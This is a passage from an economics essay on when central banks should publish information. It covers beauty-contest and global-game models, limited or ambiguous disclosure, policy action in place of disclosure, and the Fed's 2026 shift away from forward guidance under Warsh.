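This complicates Svensson's defence of disclosure, which took the precision of official information as given. With r = 0.85 and β = 1, publishing gives higher welfare than silence in the 2002 model if α is above 0.7. A silent bank with γ = 10 has a precision of 0.92 and would seem to qualify. Once it starts publishing, its precision drops to 0.51, and welfare by the 2002 measure is −1.23, compared with −1 under silence. The bank would also have to change how it forecasts, because a rule fitted to the years of silence would be wrong for the new, less informative actions.

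The model overstates the damage because its central bank collects no data of its own. A real central bank gets tax records, business surveys and bank returns as well as prices. Morris and Shin also did not put a value on what officials lose, and they left it to later work to compare that loss with the benefits of steering expectations.

### When an announcement leaves people knowing less

The public, like officials, learns from prices. In *Learning from Prices*, Amador and Weill (2010) study an economy in which everyone learns about productivity and monetary shocks from the distribution of prices they see. An announcement informs people directly, but it also makes prices less informative. Amador and Weill show that the second effect can be larger, leaving people more uncertain about the monetary shock and worse off.

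A simpler case shows when to expect this. Suppose people act once, then all see the average action with noise, and then face another decision. By that stage each person's total precision is

α + β + γκ².

Write b for β(1 − r). Compared with silence, the announcement has raised this total only if

(α + b)² > γ(α + 2b).

With β = 1, γ = 1 and r = 3/4, total precision is 2 if the central bank says nothing. It falls to 1.57 with an announcement of precision α = 1/8 and to 1.5 with α = 1/4, and returns to 2 only when α reaches about 0.96. If people don't care about matching each other (r = 0), it returns to 2 when α is about 0.62.

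An announcement at least as precise as γ always leaves people better informed, since it can destroy at most that much precision. The danger is greatest when the announcement is imprecise, prices would otherwise be a good guide, and people are keen to match each other. This resembles the 2002 result, but here people's estimates of θ get worse, whereas in the 2002 model the estimates improved but people acted badly on them. It also differs from the crowding out of research, because people still gather information and their own signals are as good as before, but others can see less of those signals.

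### When the central bank follows the market that follows it

Traders in government bonds have reason to watch the central bank because it sets the interest rate. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) builds a model on this motive. Each trader wants to choose an action close to the bank's action, with weight w, and to θ, with weight 1 − w. The bank wants its own action to match θ, and sets that action by putting weight λ on the traders' average action and 1 − λ on a survey that only the bank has seen.

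Traders who try to predict the bank have to predict each other, because the bank will copy their average. They do this even though none of them values conformity for its own sake. The coordination weight, r = wλ, rises with the bank's reliance on the market.

Traders also share a public signal, y, which in this model is a passing market story, not an official announcement. The bank's rule does not account for it. In Morris and Shin's example, the survey and the story both have a precision of 1, β is 2, and traders care only about matching the bank (w = 1). The bank's expected squared error is then λ²(1 − κ)² + (1 − λ)².

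| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Traders' weight on private signals (κ) | Bank's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.63, the best rule it could commit to | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71, the outcome if it can't commit | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A bank that relies entirely on the market learns nothing from it, because traders all follow the story and the bank follows them. The best rule makes moderate use of prices. If the bank can't commit to this rule, it will want to rely more on the market once traders have acted. Traders foresee this and use their own information less. In this example, the failure to commit adds little to the error. The circularity between the bank and the traders adds more, since the error would be only 0.10 if traders cared about θ alone and the bank chose its best weight for that case.

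Morris and Shin say that better public information has an ambiguous effect on the bank's decisions. With λ held fixed, the dividing line in their formula is α = β(1 − r). When α is below this value, more accurate public information makes the bank's decisions worse, because traders shift towards it faster than it improves.

The result depends on the bank being unable to adjust for the public signal y. If it could, it would give the market signal a weight above 1 and y a negative weight, and its error would almost vanish. Morris and Shin think no real central bank could do this when y is a fleeting narrative. It is more plausible when y is the bank's own forecast, which the bank can look up.

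### Signs of the problem in real markets

After October 1979, when the Fed began to emphasise growth in the money stock, traders started to react sharply to the weekly money figures, which the Fed had published for years. Morris and Shin cite a study by Vance Roley, which found that the variance of the change in three-month Treasury bill yields in the hour and a half around the announcement rose more than thirtyfold. Bond traders also respond far more to the monthly payroll survey than to the household survey of employment. The two surveys track the labour market about equally well, but the Fed is known to prefer the payroll figures.

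Both cases show that what officials watch affects what traders watch. This is not evidence that prices became less informative, because a trader forecasting interest rates should watch whatever the Fed watches.

In countries with formal inflation targets, long-term inflation expectations had stopped responding to recent inflation, which economists usually count as a success. Morris and Shin reply that well-anchored expectations are also uninformative. This loss of information may matter little, though. If people expect the central bank to offset every shock to inflation, long-term expectations should stay at the target, and the bank can look elsewhere for signs of trouble. Morris and Shin call their argument about deteriorating information "conjectural and speculative".

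Morris and Shin gave a more specific example in 2018, the inflation swap. One side pays a fixed rate and the other pays according to actual inflation, so the fixed rate, or swap rate, is a measure of expected inflation. Morris and Shin note that swap rates began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. If traders know that a fall in the swap rate will prompt easier policy, they will buy bonds as soon as it falls, and yields will drop before the central bank acts. But strong demand from investors for fixed payments could also have linked the two markets, and Morris and Shin leave open how much of the pattern it explains.

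### Data, intentions and reaction functions

The original theory is about information on the economy, some of which outsiders already have. But they have little independent knowledge of officials' plans for interest rates, so announcing those plans can displace little private knowledge.

A promise about interest rates can hide what traders know about the economy. If a central bank promises to hold its rate at zero for two years and everyone believes it, two-year yields will stay near zero whatever traders learn about demand, so officials who look at those yields will see the effect of their own promise. An economic forecast hides less, because traders can still disagree with it and bet on their own views.

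A central bank can also explain its reaction function without saying where it expects rates to go. Brookings' *What is a ‘reaction function’ in central banking?* describes this as explaining which developments would change officials' decisions and how they weigh competing risks. It distinguishes this from forward guidance, which gives the likely course of policy if the economy develops as expected.

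A central bank that explains its reaction function should find market prices easier to interpret. Suppose traders expect the bank to raise its rate by 1.5 percentage points. If they know that it raises rates by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation, officials can infer that traders expect one point of excess inflation. If traders think the response might be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, the same expected rise is consistent with excess inflation of anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The yield then reflects both traders' views about the economy and their guesses about the bank, and officials can't separate the two.

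The 2018 model supports the same conclusion. Its central bank does best when it commits in advance to a rule for using market signals and traders know the rule.

### The Fed says less

Warsh told senators in April 2026 that he did not believe in forward guidance. At his first meeting as chair, in June, the committee removed the forward-looking language from its statement, and Warsh declined to add his own dot to the dot plot. He also announced five task forces, one of which is to review how the Fed communicates, according to *'We have a task force for that'* (Campbell 2026). *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes to Federal Reserve* (Cortright 2026) reports that he would not commit to keeping the press conferences that follow each meeting.

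His reasoning that day was close to Morris and Shin's. He called market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and said that officials lose that information when markets are only "reflecting back what we've said". He argued that the Fed would learn more from investors if they watched the economy instead of the Fed.

In his Jackson Hole speech on 28 August, Warsh called this a "hall-of-mirrors problem". If markets rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, both are more likely to miss new developments. He added that the resulting mistakes would most hurt people without financial assets, who suffer from inflation and lost jobs.

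For the hall of mirrors, Warsh's footnotes cite a 2004 speech by Bernanke on what policy makers can learn from asset prices and a 2018 paper by Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam on the bond market and the Fed's gradual rate changes. For the claim that the problem leads to policy errors, Warsh cites Morris and Shin's 2002 paper, which is an odd choice because nobody in its model learns from prices. He does not cite their 2005 and 2018 papers there, although both model the problem.

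The 2018 model would support only part of the policy. In the model, the circularity arises because traders want to predict the bank and the bank relies on traders. Ending guidance changes neither, and Warsh said in the speech that market participants will always try to anticipate the Fed's next move. The model's remedy is for the bank to rely less on market prices, whereas Warsh hopes to learn more from them.

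It soon proved hard to give no guidance. Warsh joked that the outline of his speech should not be called forward guidance. But he also said that the Fed had work to do on inflation, and investors took this to mean that rates would probably rise, according to the Clark Center's *Clearer communications* (2026). Lee's *Early rate hike ahead of Fed's move minimized economic costs* (2026) reports that the Fed raised its rate in September by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 per cent, its first increase since July 2023.

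Guidance can also constrain officials, which is a separate argument against it. Christina Romer said in June 2026 that the Fed kept policy loose for so long after inflation surged in 2021 partly because it had promised to. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, has also said that inflexible guidance can get in the way of policy, and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, regrets having felt bound by guidance. This argument would hold even if prices were perfectly informative, and the evidence for it from 2021 is more direct than any evidence for the hall of mirrors. Engstrom's finding that forecasts move too slowly away from old dots is consistent with either argument.

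### What the Fed's critics want instead

In *The Fed's New Approach*, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of finance experts whether substantially less guidance and communication would measurably improve how financial markets function over Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by confidence, 12 per cent agreed, 31 per cent were uncertain and 56 per cent disagreed, including 3 per cent who disagreed strongly. Stefan Nagel and Douglas Diamond were both uncertain. Nagel expected more volatility but thought that some past guidance had confused people, and Diamond noted that guidance is most useful when interest rates are near zero.

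Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, raised the objection most relevant to the theory. She argued that unless the Fed explains how its policy depends on the economy, it won't be able to infer the market's view of the economy, as Warsh wants to do. Yields combine that view with investors' expectations about policy, and the Fed knows neither. If the Fed stays silent, prices reflect less of what it has said but more guesswork about what it will do.

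Warsh has resisted this, saying in the speech that economists do not understand the economy well enough to write down a reliable rule, and that forecasts meant to illustrate the reaction function work better in theory than in practice. His scepticism about a mechanical rule is reasonable, but Mester's objection doesn't require one. Warsh himself wrote, in a 2014 review for the Bank of England, that well-communicated policy helps people understand how officials are likely to react to new information. At the July 2026 press conference he repeatedly refused to explain why the Fed had held rates while inflation was above target, according to Central Banking's *Will Kevin Warsh’s communications gambit pay off?*. Fortune (2026) reported that Wall Street would put up with less communication, but not with none at all.

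When an interviewer pressed him on the same point that month, Warsh replied that markets understood the Fed quite well, since volatility, bond yields and inflation expectations had all fallen. Calm markets are some evidence that silence does not cause turmoil, but they don't show that prices have become more informative. A better test would be to compare how much yields moved on the release of inflation and employment figures before and after June 2026. The movements should be larger after that date if traders are now paying closer attention to the economy.

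Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, writing in Money and Banking, think the Fed's reaction function is hard to read because the Fed publishes too little about it. A high dot, meaning a high interest-rate projection, could come from an official who expects high inflation, or from one who expects ordinary inflation and would respond to it forcefully. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want the Fed to publish each official's name and forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth next to that official's dot. The Fed already collects the forecasts but waits five years to reveal which ones go with which dot. They also want it to publish how officials would respond to unusual scenarios, because behaviour in ordinary times may be a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis. Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy also want scenarios and would have the committee write them, whereas Bernanke would leave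 that to the staff.

The 2005 model implies that traders who rely on this plan's nineteen sets of named forecasts will reveal less of their own information about the economy. Scenarios avoid much of this problem, because a statement of what the Fed would do if inflation reached 4 per cent gives nobody a new reason to expect inflation of 4 per cent. If officials mainly want to learn from prices, they have a better case for cutting back on forecasts than for withholding how they would respond to events.

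The Fed has not settled on a replacement for its old approach. In July, Halaschak (2026) reported in *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* that academics and chief executives made up much of the task forces, and that Fed specialists would support them. In August, Warsh described early talks with the task forces' leaders as encouraging, but said their recommendations would come later and would not affect current decisions. A guest commentary that Kotok (2026) introduced in *The Fed* on 12 November still discussed the "potential value" of five "planned" task forces.

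### The Bank of Korea says more

As governor of the Bank of Korea since April 2026, Shin has to decide how much to publish while also reading the market's response. The bank's new dot plot signals likely policy, and in their 2018 paper he and Morris worried that traders would follow such announcements too closely. Shin has kept the dot plot pending its planned review and is looking for a "sweet spot" in forward guidance, according to Thomson. That approach fits his models better than silence or a detailed rate path would, since he and Morris found that a central bank should make some use of market signals without depending on them.

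The bank also publishes economic forecasts. On 26 November it raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 2.9 to 4.1 per cent, mostly because of the semiconductor boom, and lifted its interest rate to 3.25 per cent. Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*, reports that this was the largest upward revision since the bank began forecasting the following year's growth in 2008. Chipmakers and their suppliers probably saw the boom in their own order books before the bank did. The 2005 model implies that the bank would have noticed sooner if those firms had acted on what they saw there and paid less attention to its forecast.

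## Alternatives to publishing everything or nothing

Morris and Shin's advice to publish everything or nothing comes from a model in which officials can change only the precision of an announcement that everyone hears. Real officials can decide who hears an announcement and how clearly to word it, or they can act on what they know and say nothing. A government could also change people's incentives so that they no longer overreact.

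### Telling only some people

Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, keep Morris and Shin's payoffs but let only a share P of the population see the public signal. Everyone else sets their action a equal to their private signal x.

Suppose the people who see y give it a weight of w. Its weight in the average action is then only Pw, so an informed person expects the average action to be (1 − Pw)E(θ) + Pwy. The best response is

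a = (1 − rPw)E(θ) + rPwy.

In equilibrium the total weight on y in this expression must equal w, which gives

w = α/[α + β(1 − rP)].

This is the usual formula with rP in place of r. If only half the population receives the signal, those who receive it respond as if their wish to match others were half as strong, because half of the people they want to match can't react to the signal.

As P rises, more people get useful information, but each of them overreacts more. The best share is

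P* = (α + β)/(3rβ),

or everyone if this is above 1. When P* is below 1, informed people give the signal exactly one and a half times the weight its accuracy deserves. The table shows the results for β = 1 and r = 3/4, where welfare is −1 if nobody sees the signal.

| Precision of the announcement (α) | Best share to inform | Welfare if everyone is informed | Welfare at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
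| 1/8 | 50% | −1.33 | −0.96 |
| 1/2 | 67% | −1 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 89% | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 100% | −0.41 | −0.41 |

If officials choose the audience well, a more precise announcement always helps, so they have no reason to withhold it entirely. They should tell everyone once α/β, the ratio of public to private precision, reaches 3r − 1, which is always the case when the announcement is at least twice as precise as private information. At equal precision, which Svensson thought a conservative assumption, a limited audience can still be better in theory, but the gain in the table is only about 0.01.

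The case for a limited audience is also weaker if agreement has value. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, work out the best share of people to inform under a more general measure of welfare. In terms of r*, that share is (α + β)/[β(3r − 2r*)]. If this is above 1, or the denominator is not positive, it is best to tell everyone. For the poor forecast in the first row, the best share rises from 50 per cent when r* is 0 to 90 per cent when r* is 0.5, and it is best to tell everyone once r* is above about 0.56.

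### Leaks and unfair access

A central bank can limit its audience by briefing a few journalists or banks, or by giving speeches that it doesn't broadcast. Cornand and Heinemann report that the International Monetary Fund commonly released information to a small number of journalists from selected media. A bank can also bury a figure deep in its website. An analyst who finds it there has less reason to think that others have found it too. (The staff forecasts that the Fed once put online by accident are an unintended example.)

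Cornand and Heinemann think informed traders have little reason to leak news, because a trader who shares a forecast loses an advantage over everyone who didn't have it. In their simulations, spreading the news beyond the best share of traders could benefit a trader only if private information was more precise than the announcement, the wish to match other traders was strong and the trader's own signal was far from the public one. Even then, the trader would do best to pass on a distorted version, which other traders should expect and discount. This argument is reasonable for traders, but it doesn't cover journalists, who earn their living by publishing what they learn. Baeriswyl and Cornand doubt that a central bank could keep important news within a small audience for long.

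The objection that partial release is unfair is harder to dismiss. If the central bank gives the poor forecast to half of all firms, the informed firms get an average payoff of −0.11 and the uninformed firms −0.36. Every firm would get −0.25 if the bank stayed silent and −0.33 if it gave everyone the forecast. The uninformed firms are therefore worse off than under either of those policies. The bank has given half of all firms a large advantage over the rest to raise the average payoff by only 0.01 compared with silence.

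In the model, average welfare is the same whether the central bank informs a fixed group or picks people at random each time. But random selection would even out the gains over many announcements, unlike briefing the same few banks each time. Cornand and Heinemann also expect banks with close ties to officials to press for an audience even smaller than the one that is best for welfare.

### Why it matters who hears

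The formula for P* assumes that everyone is equally influential. In Murayama's network model, influence can vary, and an announcement can do harm when links are concentrated on a few hubs. The group as a whole loses only if at least one person both relies heavily on the public signal and has many followers. This can't happen if every link is equally strong in both directions.

The table uses Murayama's example of Ann, Bob and Carol to compare different audiences. Bob and Carol want to match each other closely, and followers like Ann want to match Bob, but less strongly. The numbers are the same as before, with sixteen followers.

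| Who gets the forecast | Loss to Bob and to Carol, each | Loss to each follower | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.95 | 1.30 | 24.7 |
| Everybody | 0.40 | 1.49 | 24.7 |
| Only Bob and Carol | 0.40 | 2.31 | 37.8 |
| Only the followers | 1.95 | 1.20 | 23.1 |
| Everybody, but Carol gets a separate forecast of equal quality | 1.76 | 1.11 | 21.2 |

Telling only Bob and Carol is by far the worst choice. They agree closely on a forecast that may be wrong, and the followers can neither see the forecast nor predict where Bob will go. Yet this is roughly what a central bank does when it briefs a few large dealers whom the rest of the market follows. (With only one follower, telling everybody would be best, because Bob and Carol's gain would dominate.)

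Murayama uses the comparison in the last row to explain why Ann suffers. Everyone is as well informed about θ as when they all see the same forecast, but Bob's and Carol's errors are no longer the same, so the two rely on their forecasts much less.

A follower with her own forecast may keep it private for fear that others will overreact to it. This can hurt the group, since the others would have gained from seeing it.

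### Speaking less clearly

A central bank can also make the same statement to everyone but word it so that people interpret it in different ways. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, joked in 1987 that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence".

In Baeriswyl and Cornand's model of this strategy, each person reads the public signal with an extra error of variance v, independent of other people's errors. The weight that people give to their own reading falls to

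α/[α + β(1 − r) + αβv].

Ambiguity turns out to be equivalent to a limited audience. It produces the same average weight on the announcement, and the same welfare, as telling a share P when

v = [(1 − P)/P] × (1/α + 1/β).

For the poor forecast, telling half of all firms is equivalent to an ambiguous announcement with v = 9, which each firm misreads by about 3 percentage points. Welfare is −0.96 in both cases, but under ambiguity all firms have the same expected payoff.

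This doesn't contradict Morris and Shin's finding that a blurred forecast can be worse than either extreme, because everyone in their model sees the same blurred number. Ambiguity helps only if people interpret it differently. If the extra error with a variance of 9 were common to all firms, welfare would be −1.27, hardly better than the −1.33 from a clear announcement.

Baeriswyl and Cornand tested both strategies on 126 participants in Strasbourg, mainly students, in groups of seven with r = 0.85. Private hints fell within 10 of θ. The public hint fell within 10 of θ in twelve groups and within 15 in the other six. In one stage, everyone saw the same public hint. In another, only five of the seven saw it, and the other two had to play their private hint. In a third, each player saw their own version of the public hint, with an extra error added. The table shows the average weight on the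 public hint, with a weight of zero for players who didn't see it.

| | Equally precise hints, equilibrium | Equally precise hints, measured | Poorer public hint, equilibrium | Poorer public hint, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees a clear hint | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Five of seven see it | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Everyone sees a separate version | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

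Both strategies reduced the weight considerably, but Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) stress in the published version that it fell by less than theory predicts. In the groups with equally precise hints, the weight fell by about 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.37, mostly because players had reacted less to the clear hint than predicted.

But the limited audience didn't work as the theory predicts. With equally precise hints, informed players should have cut the weight they put on the public hint from 0.87 to 0.70, since two people in their group couldn't react to it. They gave it 0.67, compared with 0.68 when everyone saw it. Players who relied heavily on the public hint when everyone saw it mostly did so again when only five saw it. The average weight fell because two players in each group had no public hint to use.

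This is a serious problem for Cornand and Heinemann's proposal. If informed people give the public information the same weight however few of them there are, each additional informed person changes welfare by the same amount in Morris and Shin's model. It is then best to inform either everyone or nobody, so limiting the audience has no advantage.

Players changed their behaviour when they saw separate versions, but perhaps not because they were thinking about each other. Many weighted the two hints equally, and they did so even more often in the groups where the equilibrium weight was below one half. They may have done this only because they were unsure.

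The experiment's payoffs rewarded agreement, so it can't show which strategy is better for welfare in the beauty contest. With equally precise hints, players averaged 306 points a round when everyone saw the clear hint, 180 when they saw separate versions of it, and 171 when only a limited audience saw it. With the limited audience, informed players averaged 270 points, while uninformed players lost an average of 75.

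Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguous announcements to announcements made to a limited audience, because ambiguity is fairer and harder for the media to undo. They quote Laurence Meyer, then a Fed governor, who complained in 1998 that a single speech could produce ten different interpretations. But readers compare interpretations, and if news agencies and analysts settle on the same mistaken one, readers' separate errors become a common error and most of the benefit is lost.

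Being ambiguous about a number is also difficult. Baeriswyl and Cornand suggest that a central bank could publish a wider range of uncertainty around its inflation forecast. But if the range were wider than the staff believed, the bank would be misleading the public, and people who found out would have reason to distrust its later forecasts. A wider range might also make everyone trust the central figure less without making them read it differently.

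### Acting on the information instead

A central bank that expects strong demand can raise interest rates to offset it, whether or not it publishes its forecast. James and Lawler add this kind of policy to Morris and Shin's model. The bank has a private estimate z of θ, with precision α. It uses policy to cancel δz, where δ is public knowledge, so the action that suits conditions is now θ − δz instead of θ.

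A firm that sees only its private signal x has no better guess than x for either θ or z. It therefore sets a = (1 − δ)x and misses its target by

(1 − δ) × (the firm's error) + δ × (the bank's error).

This is the same miss as if the firm had seen the bank's estimate and given it a weight of δ. The bank can therefore set the weight itself, ideally at the level that accuracy justifies, α/(α + β). For the poor forecast, δ is 1/9 and welfare is −0.89, which is better than the −0.96 from a limited audience. No other use of the two signals would do better.

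The bank should not try to offset its whole estimate. If it did (δ = 1), firms would expect policy to deal with any change in demand and would ignore their own information. Welfare would then depend entirely on the bank's poor forecast and fall to −8.

If the bank also publishes z, the benefit of policy disappears. Firms then know exactly what policy will do and allow for it in their plans, but they still overreact to z as a guide to θ. Welfare is −1.33 for any δ. James and Lawler find that when the bank chooses the optimal δ, more precise disclosure always does harm, for any r between 0 and 1 and however good the bank's information is. Svensson's point about the quality of official forecasts therefore doesn't justify disclosure here. James and Lawler get the same result with a different payoff, for which r* is r(2 − r), which is above r, and publishing would help if there were no policy.

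James and Lawler note that their result assumes the bank is the only source of public information, can adjust policy at no cost and has only one objective. The bank must also be able to commit to a value of δ. The most doubtful assumption, though, is that nobody sees the policy before acting.

Suppose the bank estimates demand growth at 5 per cent and firms see the bank cancel 0.56 points of it. Since firms know that the bank cancels a fraction δ = 1/9 of its estimate, they can work out the estimate, and the bank might as well have published it. Before 1994 the Fed didn't announce its rate changes, but reporters could still work them out. The model probably fits firms that have already set their prices for the year better than it fits bond traders, who react within minutes.

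Baeriswyl and Cornand studied the problem of visible actions in *The signaling role of policy actions* (2010), which models firms' price setting as a beauty contest. Their 2012 paper cites it for the point that disclosure can do harm when the information makes economic inefficiencies worse. Information about higher markups is a likely example, since Angeletos, Iovino and La'O found that better information about markups usually lowers welfare. A central bank that changes its interest rate because markups have risen may reveal the rise to firms, so it might do better to respond less strongly than it would if firms couldn't see the rate.

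Kohlhas (2020), in *An informational rationale for action over disclosure*, compares using official information to set a policy instrument, such as a tax or an interest rate, with disclosing it. The paper studies a broader class of economies, where people also learn from one another, and gives conditions under which a policy maker should rely only on the instrument or only on disclosure.

Acting without publishing can also help people learn about demand. In the example above, firms' average action moves by 8/9 of a point for each point of θ if the bank acts and says nothing, but by only 2/3 of a point if it publishes the forecast and takes no action. Anyone who observes the average action with some noise therefore learns more about demand when the bank acts silently. But a bank that never explained its decisions would be hard to hold to account, which was Kohn's objection to opacity.

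### Making disclosure safe

*Policy with Dispersed Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2009) proposes that the government change the incentives of people who would misuse information, instead of keeping the information from them. The main tool, described in the 2007 working paper version, is a marginal tax rate that depends on how active the whole economy turns out to be.

A simple version for the beauty contest shows how this works. Once ā and θ are known, each person pays a tax of

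2t × a × (ā − θ),

and the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. The best action becomes

a = (1 − r + t)E(θ) + (r − t)E(ā),

so the tax lowers the coordination weight from r to r − t. If t = r − r*, people use their information as a planner would want. In Morris and Shin's model, this means setting t equal to r.

Suppose firms think a published forecast may be too high. They expect other firms to follow it, but they also expect a higher tax on activity if this makes the economy too active. The expected tax removes the reward for following other firms, and the government can set the tax without knowing what information any firm has. A tax rate that depended only on θ would not be enough, because it would weaken firms' response to their private signals as much as their response to the forecast. It could, however, help with the separate problem of people who would respond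 to θ too strongly or too weakly even if they knew it.

With the right tax, publishing the poor forecast raises welfare from −1 to −0.89 instead of lowering it to −1.33. Angeletos and Pavan find that suitable policies of this kind guarantee that any additional information raises welfare. James and Lawler accept that deciding how much to disclose then becomes trivial. If people coordinate too little, as Hellwig's firms do, the tax t is negative and rewards them for acting alike.

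A central bank can't levy such a tax, and a government would find it hard to run. Firms would not know their tax rate until after the event, and official output figures often change for years afterwards. The government would also need to know r*, which people's behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose it assumed that r* was 0 and set t to 3/4, but r* was really 3/4, so no correction was needed. The loss from the poor forecast, measured by (1 − r*)V + D, would rise from 0.67 to 0.81, which is still less than the loss of 1 from silence.

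Monetary policy might do part of the same job without a tax, since r is lower under a stricter central bank in Svensson's example.

In financial markets, a tax also has to account for how much research traders do. Pavan and colleagues find that, in general, no policy based only on an asset's price and each trader's own volume can make both research and trading efficient. A policy can achieve both if the authorities can verify how much information traders acquire, or if taxes can depend on the total volume of trade. Total volume is much easier to observe than information acquisition, at least for assets that trade on an exchange.

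## Disclosure when a run is possible

In the models so far, people can adjust their actions by small amounts. But a currency speculator often has to choose between attacking and holding off, and a bank depositor between withdrawing money and leaving it in. An attack or a run pays only if enough other people join in, so a small change in what people know can decide whether a currency or a bank survives.

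### Attacking a currency

Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, describes a standard version of the problem. A central bank has promised to hold its exchange rate at a fixed level, or peg. Each of a very large number of speculators can bet against the currency at a cost of c, and receives 1 if the bank gives up the peg. The fundamental, θ, is now the strength of the peg, and the bank gives up the peg if the share of speculators who bet against the currency is at least θ.

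Suppose everyone knows θ. If θ is zero or less, the peg falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks. For values in between, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. The peg then falls if speculators expect it to fall, and the model doesn't determine when that will happen.

In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), Morris and Shin showed that a little noise in speculators' private signals leaves only one equilibrium. A speculator whose signal is very low will attack whatever others do. That makes an attack more attractive to someone with a slightly higher signal, who then attacks too, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from speculators whose signals are so high that they would never attack. The two chains meet at a single cut-off signal, x*, and every speculator with a signal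 below it attacks. Economists call these global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993.

Without a public signal, the weakest peg that survives is easy to find. A speculator whose signal is exactly the cut-off x* can't tell whether most other signals are higher or lower, so every share of attackers from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Let θ* be the strength at which the peg only just falls, where the share attacking is also θ*. The speculator at the cut-off thinks the share will be at least this high with probability 1 − θ*, and is indifferent about attacking if that probability equals c. So θ* = 1 − c, and with c = 1/2 the peg falls whenever its strength is below one half. A tax on currency trades, which Metz mentions as a possible policy, would raise c and protect weaker pegs.

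### How a precise announcement brings back self-fulfilling attacks

Now add a public signal, y, with precision α. The share of speculators who attack when the peg's strength is θ is Φ[√β(x* − θ)], where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given number. This share must equal θ* when θ = θ*, and the speculator at the cut-off must think that the peg will fall with probability c. Combining the two conditions gives

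θ* = Φ[(α/√β)(θ* − y) − √(1 + α/β) × Φ⁻¹(c)].

The right side rises with θ*, and its slope is never more than α/√β divided by √(2π), because the normal curve is never higher than 1/√(2π). If that slope is at most 1, the two sides are equal at only one value of θ*. There is therefore a single equilibrium, whatever the announcement turns out to be, if and only if

α/√β ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5.

With β = 1, this allows α up to about 2.5. Suppose instead that α = 4, c = 1/2 and the central bank announces a strength of 0.5. The equation then has three solutions, at about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. A peg with any strength between 0.03 and 0.97 could survive or fall, depending on what speculators expect of each other. At this α, only announcements between 0.41 and 0.59 allow more than one equilibrium. At α = 10, that range widens to between 0.21 and 0.79.

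An announcement is dangerous here if it is so precise that speculators can use it to predict each other, whereas in the beauty contest the harm comes from announcements much less precise than private information. (The 2004 investment model has a similar threshold.) The maximum precision that avoids a second equilibrium is proportional to the square root of β. With β = 1, the announcement can be 2.5 times as precise as a private signal, but with β = 100 it can be only a quarter as precise.

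In *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) studied what happens as public and private signals both become nearly perfect. The self-fulfilling equilibria return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private variance. For example, if private standard errors fall to a tenth of their former size, public ones need to fall only to a bit less than a third of theirs. So policy makers cannot count on a single equilibrium in a country where everyone is well informed and the central bank publishes good data.

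A second equilibrium can sometimes help the peg. With no announcement and c = 1/2, a peg with a strength of 0.4 is certain to fall, but with a very precise announcement it might survive. Metz doubts that anyone would choose that gamble, even for a weak peg.

### Good news, bad news and the average announcement

Precision matters even when there is only one equilibrium. The table shows θ*, the strength below which the peg falls, for β = 1 and c = 1/2.

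| Precision of the announcement (α) | Announced strength 0.8 | Announced strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no announcement) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

When the announcement is more precise, good news protects the peg more and bad news endangers it more. Speculators believe a precise bad figure, and they know that others believe it too and are more likely to attack. Better private information weakens both effects because speculators then pay less attention to the announcement. In this example, quadrupling the precision of private information (β) has the same effect as halving the precision of the announcement (α).

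Metz concludes that more precise public information makes a crisis more likely when fundamentals are bad and less likely when they are good, since bad fundamentals tend to produce bad announcements. That inference fails in this example. A peg with a true strength of 0.6 would survive if there were no announcement. With an announcement, averaged over its possible errors, the peg falls 36 per cent of the time when α = 1/2, 40 per cent when α = 1 and 43 per cent when α = 2. A more precise announcement is less likely to be badly wrong, but speculators respond more strongly to whatever error remains. For a peg with a strength of 0.4, the chance of collapse drops from 64 to 57 per cent over the same range of α.

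So a central bank with a fairly strong peg can gain from precision once it knows its figures look good, but may lose from promising precision in advance. Metz assumes the bank must choose α before it sees the data. A bank that could choose afterwards would want to be precise about good news and vague about bad news, and speculators would soon learn to treat vagueness as a warning. The model also leaves out welfare, and a country with an overvalued currency might be better off if the attack succeeded.

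### When the price is the public signal

A central bank that says nothing may still face a well-coordinated attack, because speculators can watch prices. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), give the example of Argentina. The forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits deteriorated throughout 2001, and the press covered both closely. The country then devalued, defaulted and suspended bank payments.

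In their model, speculators first trade an asset whose payout depends on θ, and then decide whether to attack. The price reflects their private signals, blurred by random changes in the supply of the asset. If s is traders' aversion to risk multiplied by the standard deviation of supply, the price works like a public signal with precision

α = β²/s².

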